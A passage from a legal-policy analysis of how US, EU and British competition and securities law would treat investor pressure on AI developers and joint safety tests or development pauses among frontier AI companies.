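The large fund managers have also become less willing to support such requests. BlackRock backed more than 40 percent of environmental and social proposals in 2021 and under 2 percent in 2025, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights.

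The proposals come from investors with different politics. The National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative group, filed the data proposal at Alphabet, while a pension plan of the United Church of Canada was behind the one on the audit committee. A plaintiff who inferred a conspiracy from similar votes on AI would have to explain why these two investors would conspire.

Microsoft faces the largest joint filing among these companies at its meeting on 8 December 2026. Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026) says that a Catholic religious order and 55 other shareholders, who together own more than $300 million of Microsoft's shares, have refiled the human rights proposal. A year earlier, 60 filers owned $80 million. This year's filers particularly want to know whether armies and other customers misuse the company's technology. They are acting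 together, but they ask one company about its own customers, so it is hard to see how this would harm competition.

The World Benchmarking Alliance, a non-profit that ranks companies, has organized investors to ask companies across the technology industry to publish principles for ethical AI and show how they apply them. Some of these companies compete with each other, but each can meet the request without changing what it sells or when.

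Votes on shareholder proposals may soon become rarer. In 2026 the SEC's staff largely stopped reviewing companies' decisions to leave proposals off the ballot, and investors submitted about 789 proposals, down from 951 the year before, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *The 2026 Proxy Season* (2026). Four of the twelve proposals Amazon tried to exclude in 2025 still reached a vote, but none of the seven it tried to exclude in 2026 did, according to Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals*.

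On 16 September the SEC (2026) proposed abolishing Rule 14a-8 and leaving shareholder proposals to state law and companies' own rules. The proposal would also end the type of public notice that the Microsoft filers used to make their case. Microsoft has agreed to preserve shareholders' right to make proposals through 2027 (Holloway, 2026). Investor advocates were still asking Congress to oppose the change on 1 December, when McRitchie (2026) published talking points for them. If the SEC abolishes the rule, investors may rely more on private letters and meetings, which a plaintiff would find more suspicious than a public vote.

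### When talking to management becomes pressure

Securities law also discourages investors from pressing companies too hard, separately or together. An investor with more than 5 percent of a listed company's voting shares must report its holding. If it does not aim to change or influence control of the company, it can usually file a short form, Schedule 13G. Otherwise it must disclose its plans on Schedule 13D and update the filing promptly. The largest index fund managers depend on the short form because they own more than 5 percent of many companies.

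On 11 February 2025 the SEC's staff issued stricter guidance on when an investor loses the short form. White & Case's *Under pressure* compares it with the previous version. A summary republished by the Shareholder Forum (2025) explains that an investor can still tell managers what it thinks and how that may affect its votes. It can't use the short form if it calls for a sale of the company or the election of rival directors. An investor who "exerts pressure" for a particular change, for example by telling managers that it will oppose directors unless they adopt a policy, falls between these two cases.

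An investor can imply a threat to vote against a director without stating it, which makes ordinary stewardship harder to judge. Before the SEC staff issued its guidance, a commentator quoted by Mondaq called it "an open question" whether such an implicit threat amounts to influencing control. The guidance makes the threat riskier, though it gives only the staff's view and does not bind a court. BlackRock and Vanguard briefly paused their meetings with companies after it came out. In *New SEC Staff Guidance on “Passive Investor” Status for Schedule 13G* (2025), Cleary Gottlieb expected large investors to become more cautious.

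Investors who agree to act together in buying, holding, voting or selling shares can also become a "group", whose holdings the SEC adds together. Under SEC guidance from October 2023, they can generally discuss a company, meet its managers together or jointly file an advisory proposal without becoming a group. Committing to vote together against directors is much riskier. If a group that seeks to influence control owns more than 10 percent of a company's shares, its members may have to give the company any profit they make by buying and selling those shares within six months. An index fund could hardly avoid such trades, because it buys or sells shares almost every day as customers add and withdraw money.

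Investors can vote alike without any agreement because many take advice from the same two firms, ISS and Glass Lewis. Cooley's *2026 Proxy Season Highlights* (2026) found that voting results differed sharply depending on what ISS recommended. ISS may partly be recommending what investors already favour, but its critics see its advice as a way for investors to coordinate.

Florida sued both firms in November 2025 under its consumer protection and antitrust laws. The following month, President Trump ordered the FTC to examine whether proxy advisers were breaking antitrust law, and the SEC to consider whether investors who follow their advice could form a group. Texas passed a law requiring advisers to disclose when their advice rests on something other than shareholders' financial interests, but in August 2025 a federal judge temporarily blocked the state from enforcing it against the two firms.

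These actions also affect investors in AI. If an adviser recommended that funds support the same safety test at every developer, a plaintiff might call the adviser the hub of a conspiracy. A fund could answer that claim more easily if it had written its own voting policy and sometimes rejected the adviser's recommendations.

### Three funds and two developers

No court has decided whether investors may jointly press AI companies to delay a model. The preliminary ruling in the coal case is the closest guide.

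Suppose three fund managers, Ash, Birch and Cedar, each own 6 percent of each of two competing AI developers, Delta and Echo. Both developers are publicly listed, with one vote per share and no controlling founder. Each manager thinks both developers should hold back their next models until the models pass an independent safety test.

Asset managers might begin by voting separately for proposals that ask each developer to publish the results of its safety tests. Because the managers have made no agreement, Section 1 of the Sherman Act does not apply. Section 7 of the Clayton Act requires no agreement, but a plaintiff would struggle to show that publishing test results lessened competition. Each manager can also keep using the short ownership form, Schedule 13G. The risk rises if the proposals ask for release dates or plans for future training, because developers Delta and Echo could then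 see that neither needs to hurry. In Texas v. BlackRock, the states made a similar complaint about the disclosure of coal companies' production plans.

Now Ash alone asks both companies to delay. Ash still has no agreement with the other funds, but it is using shares in two competitors to seek less output from both, so it could lose the solely-for-investment exemption. Its best defence is that a 6 percent stake is too small to change either company's plans. Ash's position would be much worse if it told Delta that Echo was willing to wait. It would be carrying assurances between competitors, as Toys "R" Us did, and a court might find that Delta and Echo had agreed with each other, which could be illegal per se.

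A joint letter proves that the funds are acting together, so what they ask for matters more. An agreement to ask only for test results barely restricts competition. If they ask both developers to withhold models until they pass the test, the letter is direct evidence that the funds agreed to seek less output. The states in the coal case had no such direct evidence. A court that followed the coal ruling would apply the rule of reason, and a subscriber who sued would have to show that the letter delayed a model and that customers suffered. The funds could reduce the risk by asking each company to set its own test and timetable, whatever the other does. Such a joint recommendation probably would not make the funds a group, as long as none of them promised to vote a particular way.

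The funds take the greatest risk if they agree to vote against the directors of any company that releases an untested model. Together they own 18 percent of each company. If investors holding 80 percent of the shares vote, the funds cast 22.5 percent of the votes, so a director who would have had 95 percent support gets 72.5 percent. The director is still elected, but the board will notice the drop in support. The funds could probably no longer file the short form and would become a group with well over 10 percent. If Delta then postponed its model, a plaintiff could argue that the threat caused the delay and that the funds had used their shares to reduce competition.

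A shared threat to sell raises similar problems, because an agreement to dispose of shares can also create a group. The threat may be less credible from an index fund, which has to own the companies in its index, than from a manager who picks shares. Vanguard's coal settlement restricts both kinds of threat.

The funds could say they wanted to protect their other investments. Suppose Ash manages $5 trillion, of which $200 billion is in Delta and Echo, and a delay reduces the value of those two holdings by 1 percent, or $2 billion. If the test lowers the chance of an AI accident by half a percentage point, and the accident would destroy a tenth of the other $4.8 trillion, the delay saves $2.4 billion on average. Ash's customers gain although the developers lose, so Ash has a reason to want the delay that is unrelated to cartel profits. Birch and Cedar can do the same calculation, which helps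 explain why all three might act alike without agreeing, but it would not excuse them if they had agreed.

Outside investors can't outvote the founders at Anthropic or Alphabet, so a threat to vote against directors would have little force there. A plaintiff would find it hard to prove that the funds had delayed anything at those companies. But the Section 7 exemption also excludes investors who only attempt to lessen competition substantially, so the funds could lose it even if their threat failed.

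## How European and British law would treat the same agreements

The four companies in *Buist* also sell their models in Europe and Britain, so a pause would have to comply with European Union and British competition law. Both systems let companies defend a restrictive agreement by citing its benefits, including some that American courts exclude. But the European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, has fined competitors for limiting the development of a technology, and a waiver from the US government would not bind it.

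### Article 101 and its four conditions

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union covers any cooperation between actual or potential competitors that has the object or effect of restricting competition (Czapracka, Harjula and colleagues, 2023, *The New EU Horizontal Cooperation Antitrust Rules*). The Article's examples include agreements to "limit or control production, markets, technical development, or investment". Section 1 of the Sherman Act has no such list. A joint halt in AI development would closely fit the example of limiting "technical development".

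An agreement restricts competition "by object" if it is so likely to do harm that officials need not prove its effects. This resembles the American per se rule, except that companies can still try to justify the agreement. They have to prove that it meets four conditions:

- it improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress
- consumers receive a fair share of the benefit
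- every restriction in it is indispensable to the benefit
- it does not eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products concerned

*Competition Authority v. Beef Industry Development Society* (2008) shows how this works for a limit on output. Ireland's beef industry had too much capacity, and its main processors planned to cut it by about a quarter, with those that stayed paying the others to leave. The EU's Court of Justice held that the plan restricted competition by object, even if the processors wanted only to rescue an industry in crisis. They could raise that reason only under the four conditions. AI developers who agreed to halt would probably also have to raise their safety concerns under those conditions.

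Article 101 also covers "concerted practices", in which competitors knowingly cooperate without reaching an agreement. The Commission has applied this idea to public statements. It investigated container shipping lines for announcing future price increases, and closed the case in 2016 after 14 of them promised to change what they published. In 1993, however, the Court of Justice overturned much of a Commission decision against wood pulp producers, because there was another plausible explanation for their similar price announcements. The statements by Amodei, Altman, Musk and Hassabis would raise the same question under Article 101 as in California.

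The Commission can fine a company up to 10 percent of its worldwide turnover, or €4 billion for a developer with revenue of €40 billion. It cannot send anyone to prison. Customers can sue in national courts, but they recover only their actual losses, not triple damages.

### What the Commission allows for sustainability

The Commission has explained how wider benefits count in most detail for sustainability agreements. It covered environmental agreements in its 2001 guidelines on cooperation between competitors but dropped the subject in 2010, according to *The European Commission's new Guidelines on Sustainability Agreements* (Little, Berg and colleagues, 2023). The guidelines it adopted in June 2023 have a chapter on sustainability, which IEU Monitoring notes is defined broadly, based on the United Nations' development goals. The definition includes resilient infrastructure, so a standard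 that protected power grids from AI-enabled hacking might qualify, although the Commission did not write the chapter with AI in mind.

The chapter offers a "soft safe harbour" for shared standards. The Commission considers a standard unlikely to harm competition appreciably if it meets six conditions:

- the companies develop it openly, and any interested competitor can take part
- nobody forces outsiders to comply
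- participants may bind themselves to it, but stay free to exceed it
- they exchange only the sensitive information that the standard requires
- outsiders can adopt it later on fair terms
- it does not significantly raise prices or reduce quality, or else the participants hold no more than 20 percent of any affected market

Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *Setting a standard for sustainability guidance* (2023) calls the third condition the most striking because it protects even a binding minimum. A standard that fails one of the six conditions can still be lawful, but the companies must then assess its effects and may need to rely on the four conditions in the treaty.

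Under those conditions, benefits to the wider public count only if they also reach the consumers of the products covered, a narrower approach than some other competition agencies take, according to the law firm Mills & Reeve. In one of the Commission's examples, drivers pay more for cleaner fuel, and the cleaner air counts as a benefit because they breathe it too. In another, Europeans buy clothes made from sustainable cotton. The reduced pollution where farmers grow the cotton probably does not count, because most of the buyers do not live there.

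Lawyers disagree about whether this is generous enough. Bellis (2023) complained that the Commission is still suspicious of agreements that might raise prices, while Colangelo (2024) concluded that the Commission had cautiously kept its traditional position but considered broader benefits.

An older decision went further. In 2000 the Commission approved an agreement by nearly all of Europe's washing machine manufacturers to stop making and importing their least efficient models. It estimated that buyers would recover the higher purchase price through lower electricity bills, and that the environmental benefits to society were more than seven times the extra cost of the machines. The decision is perhaps the most useful European precedent for AI developers, because the Commission allowed competitors to agree openly to stop selling a class of harmful products.

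### Britain's exception for climate agreements

Britain's Competition Act 1998 contains a similar ban and four similar conditions. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) enforces the Act and published its Green Agreements Guidance in October 2023. Under that guidance, the CMA also counts only benefits to consumers of the products concerned for most environmental agreements. For agreements that combat climate change, it counts the benefits to everyone in the United Kingdom. Officials justified this difference by citing the exceptional scale and urgency of the threat from climate change.

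The CMA also gives companies informal advice before they act. It has promised not to fine companies that discuss an environmental agreement with it and deal with any concerns it raises, as long as they do not hide anything relevant. That protection does not stop customers from suing.

The Fairtrade Foundation was the first organization to use the service, in 2023. It wanted British supermarkets to commit jointly to buying more Fairtrade coffee, cocoa and bananas over longer periods, so that farmers could invest in growing them sustainably. The CMA told the foundation that the plan was unlikely to raise competition concerns. The amounts were small compared with what the supermarkets bought overall, and each supermarket would keep setting its own prices. This was informal advice on one proposal, and a pause by the leading AI developers would affect a much larger share of its market.

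The Commission also invites requests for informal guidance, but unlike the Dutch authority, it does not promise to refrain from imposing fines, according to Stibbe's *Solace for companies seeking guidance on sustainability agreements*.

### The German carmakers

In July 2021 the Commission fined Volkswagen about €502 million and BMW about €373 million for restricting competition in cleaning diesel exhaust. Daimler also took part, but avoided a fine of about €727 million because it had revealed the cartel.

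The carmakers used a fluid called AdBlue to remove nitrogen oxides from the exhaust. A car that uses more AdBlue can clean its exhaust better, but it needs a larger tank or more frequent refills. At regular technical meetings between 2009 and 2014, the companies agreed on tank sizes and on how far a car should travel between refills, and shared estimates of how much fluid a car would use. Each company then knew that the others would not try to clean their exhaust much better than the law required.

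The Commission treated this as a restriction by object, even though the parties had not agreed on prices or customers. It reduced the fines by 20 percent because this was the first cartel decision based entirely on a limit to technical development. Margrethe Vestager, then the competition commissioner, said the case was about "how legitimate technical cooperation went wrong".

The Commission told the carmakers that it had no objection to their common design for the AdBlue filler neck, their quality standards for the fluid or their joint work on dosing software. Those projects helped every company use the technology, whereas the agreement on tanks and refills assured each company that its competitors would not use it to its full potential.

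The carmakers had in effect agreed to limit how well they would clean exhaust gases, whereas the safe harbour for standards protects a minimum that any company may exceed. A shared safety test can also set a minimum. A pause limits how capable models may become, although its purpose is to make them safer.

### A shared safety test

*AI & Antitrust: Reconciling Tensions Between Competition Law and Cooperative AI Development* (Hua and Belfield, 2021) examined 14 forms of cooperation under EU law, ranging from sharing out windfall profits to helping a competitor to make an AI race less intense. Some were already possible, and others would matter only once AI was more advanced. The paper concluded that several could infringe Article 101.

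The paper appeared in spring 2021, shortly before the decision on the carmakers and two years before the new guidelines. The decision strengthens the paper's warning about agreements that slow technical development, while the guidelines make common standards easier to defend. A promise to stop competing with another developer and help it instead, as in OpenAI's charter, now looks riskier than a shared test.

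The leading developers could probably agree to publish a test of whether a model helps hackers, in both the EU and Britain, if any company could join the work and each remained free to decide what to do with a poor result. Whether AI safety counts as sustainability would hardly matter, because the Commission accepts ordinary technical standards on similar terms. The developers would almost certainly exceed the 20 percent limit, but they could show that the test had little effect on prices. If the test cost €5 million per model and the model had 10 million subscribers, the cost would be 50 cents per subscriber.

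Czapracka and colleagues describe a separate safe harbour that can cover joint research on better tests. It generally applies to competitors only if their combined market share is no more than 25 percent, so the leading companies would again have to assess their project individually.

If the developers also agreed not to release any model that failed, the safe harbour might not apply. The guidelines allow binding minimums, but this one could deprive customers of a model they want. The developers would then rely on the four conditions, and the washing machine decision would help them. Each could still release any model that passed and compete to pass sooner.

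They would have a harder time with Alaga and Schuett's rule that competitors must also stop when one company fails a test, because no washing machine manufacturer had to withdraw an efficient machine when a competitor's was wasteful.

### A joint halt in development

If the same developers agreed to stop training more capable models for six months, the Commission would very probably call the halt a restriction by object. Their best chance would be to satisfy the four conditions, but even the first is difficult. A halt delays technical progress, so they would have to show that it led to safer products, for instance because their engineers used the time to fix a known flaw. Nobody can measure how much a six-month halt would reduce the chance of a disaster in the way that the washing machine manufacturers could measure a machine's electricity use.

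Whether the halt meets the condition about consumers depends on whose gains count. Suppose the halt costs each of 90 million European subscribers €10, or €900 million in all. Suppose it also reduces the risk of a disaster by an amount worth €4 to each of the EU's 450 million residents, or €1.8 billion. The public gains twice what the subscribers lose, but the subscribers' share of that gain is only €360 million, so the halt fails the Commission's test. It would pass if officials counted everyone's gains, as the CMA does for climate agreements.

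If the danger were larger, so that lowering the risk was worth €12 to each person, the subscribers would gain more than they lost and the halt would meet this condition. An AI disaster that threatened everyone would threaten subscribers too, so it is more like the drivers' dirty air than the distant cotton fields. This is an advantage over American law, under which the same evidence would probably not count.

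The developers would also have to show that they could not get the benefit without the halt. The Commission accepts that companies sometimes need an agreement because the first to act would lose business to the others, a problem close to the collective action problem that Askell and colleagues described. But the Commission could answer that the EU already regulates these dangers. Since August 2025, Article 55 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, has required developers of the most capable models to test them for weaknesses, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents, according to *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* (Constantin, 2026). Since August 2026, the Commission has also been able to make a developer restrict or withdraw a dangerous model. The developers could reply that this power concerns models on the European market and does not stop a training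 run in California.

A time limit would help an agreement meet the last condition. Under the guidelines, an agreement may eliminate competition for a limited period if competition can develop normally afterwards. A six-month halt might qualify if every developer could then resume at its own pace. But a halt with no end date, or one that ended only when all the developers agreed, probably would not.

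In Britain, the developers could not rely on the Green Agreements Guidance, because AI safety is not an environmental aim. They could argue that a possible AI catastrophe deserves the same exception as climate change because its scale and urgency are similar. That argument is reasonable, but the CMA has not accepted it. The CMA could also point out that climate scientists agree about the danger in their field far more than AI researchers do.

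### What officials have said since September 2026

On 16 September the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, told the European Parliament that she would invite the main frontier developers to discuss how to "support ongoing industry efforts to pace the frontier" (The News International, *EU steps up AI safety push with frontier labs talks*, 2026). According to Stanciuc's *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown in State of the Union* (2026), she gave no date for the meeting and named no companies. It is unclear whether the meeting has taken place.

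Von der Leyen did not promise the companies any protection from competition law. Her approval might still help them get a lower fine, because the Commission can reduce fines for conduct that public authorities encouraged. *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means for Europe's Tech* (Soares and Jahangir, 2026) quotes Cori Crider of the Future of Tech Institute, who was "not thrilled" to hear von der Leyen copy Amodei's rhetoric almost wholesale in the speech.

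The EU's competition officials sounded less encouraging. Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* reports the view that competition in AI reduces risk, which is close to the opposite of Amodei's view. At about the same time, a senior American official said enforcers needed to hear more about possible safety collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem. Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition commissioner, had said on 14 September that the EU must keep its rules on technology companies and AI even if they cause conflict with other countries (RTP's *Bruxelas não pode ceder nas regras para gigantes tecnológicos e IA* (2026)). She was defending regulation, but her remark does not suggest that the EU would defer to an American exemption.

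European companies and politicians were suspicious of the developers' motives. *Europe's AI firms, playing catch-up, challenge US calls for slowdown* (Loeve, Howcroft and Ersen, 2026) reports that Mistral, Europe's leading AI company, accused its American competitors of using safety to entrench their dominance. Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported that France's finance minister, Roland Lescure, said it was plainly self-interested for the leader to ask everyone behind it to slow down. If the leaders wrote common rules that harmed Mistral, it could complain to the European Commission.

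Governments have mostly asked for rules of their own. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* that the leaders of 21 countries and the Commission wanted mandatory testing of frontier AI and possibly an international oversight body. Koopman (2026) reported in *AI minister warns tech giants cannot be trusted to police themselves* that in October the British government was preparing new safety measures and warned that the country could not rely on technology giants to police their own AI.

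A brief search up to early December 2026 found no CMA statement on whether AI developers may coordinate on safety. When Meta launched its Muse agent in Britain in November, the CMA (2026) issued a statement about consumer protection. According to *AI Antitrust* (Bologa, 2026), regulators in Europe and America were investigating whether a few companies might monopolize key parts of the AI industry. Officials with that worry are unlikely to quickly approve an agreement among the market leaders.

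### Why an American waiver would not protect a pause abroad

Amodei asked Washington for a waiver, and Constantin points out that his essay did not mention Europe. An American waiver or statute can remove liability only under American law. The Court of Justice dealt with almost this situation in the first *Wood Pulp* case in 1988. American pulp exporters had set prices for European customers through an association that a US statute exempted from antitrust law. They argued that Europe should respect the exemption, but the Court answered that American law permitted their cartel without requiring it, so they could have obeyed both legal systems by not forming the cartel.

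A binding American order to stop training would be different, because developers could not lawfully ignore it. The Court did not decide how to treat conduct that American law requires. But the July 2026 bill on AI security would only permit joint delays, so developers would be in the same position as the pulp exporters, whose agreements American law allowed but did not require.

Making the agreement in San Francisco would not protect the developers either. EU law applies if companies carry out an agreement in the EU, or if it has immediate, substantial and foreseeable effects there. Parliament gave British law a similar reach in 2024. If a halt delayed the next Claude or ChatGPT by six months, European and British subscribers would wait as long as American ones.

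Several authorities can punish the same conduct. In April 2025 the Commission fined 15 carmakers and their trade association about €458 million over the recycling of old cars, partly because they had agreed not to advertise how recyclable their cars were. On the same day the CMA announced fines of nearly £78 million for related conduct in Britain.

Developers have only limited ways to seek permission in Europe. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) explains that the Commission has no waiver to give because it stopped granting individual exemptions in 2004. Since then, companies have had to judge for themselves whether their agreements are legal. The Commission can still declare, on its own initiative and in the public interest, that Article 101 does not apply to an agreement, but it appears never to have done so.

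Britain has a more practical mechanism, which lets ministers exclude agreements from the Competition Act for "exceptional and compelling reasons of public policy". An order made in March 2020 let supermarkets cooperate to keep food on the shelves during the pandemic, but did not let them share information about prices or costs. A similar order for AI could last for a fixed period and cover only certain models, and it would also block claims under the act by British customers. But it would have no effect in the EU or the United States, so a worldwide halt would still need a separate legal basis in each.
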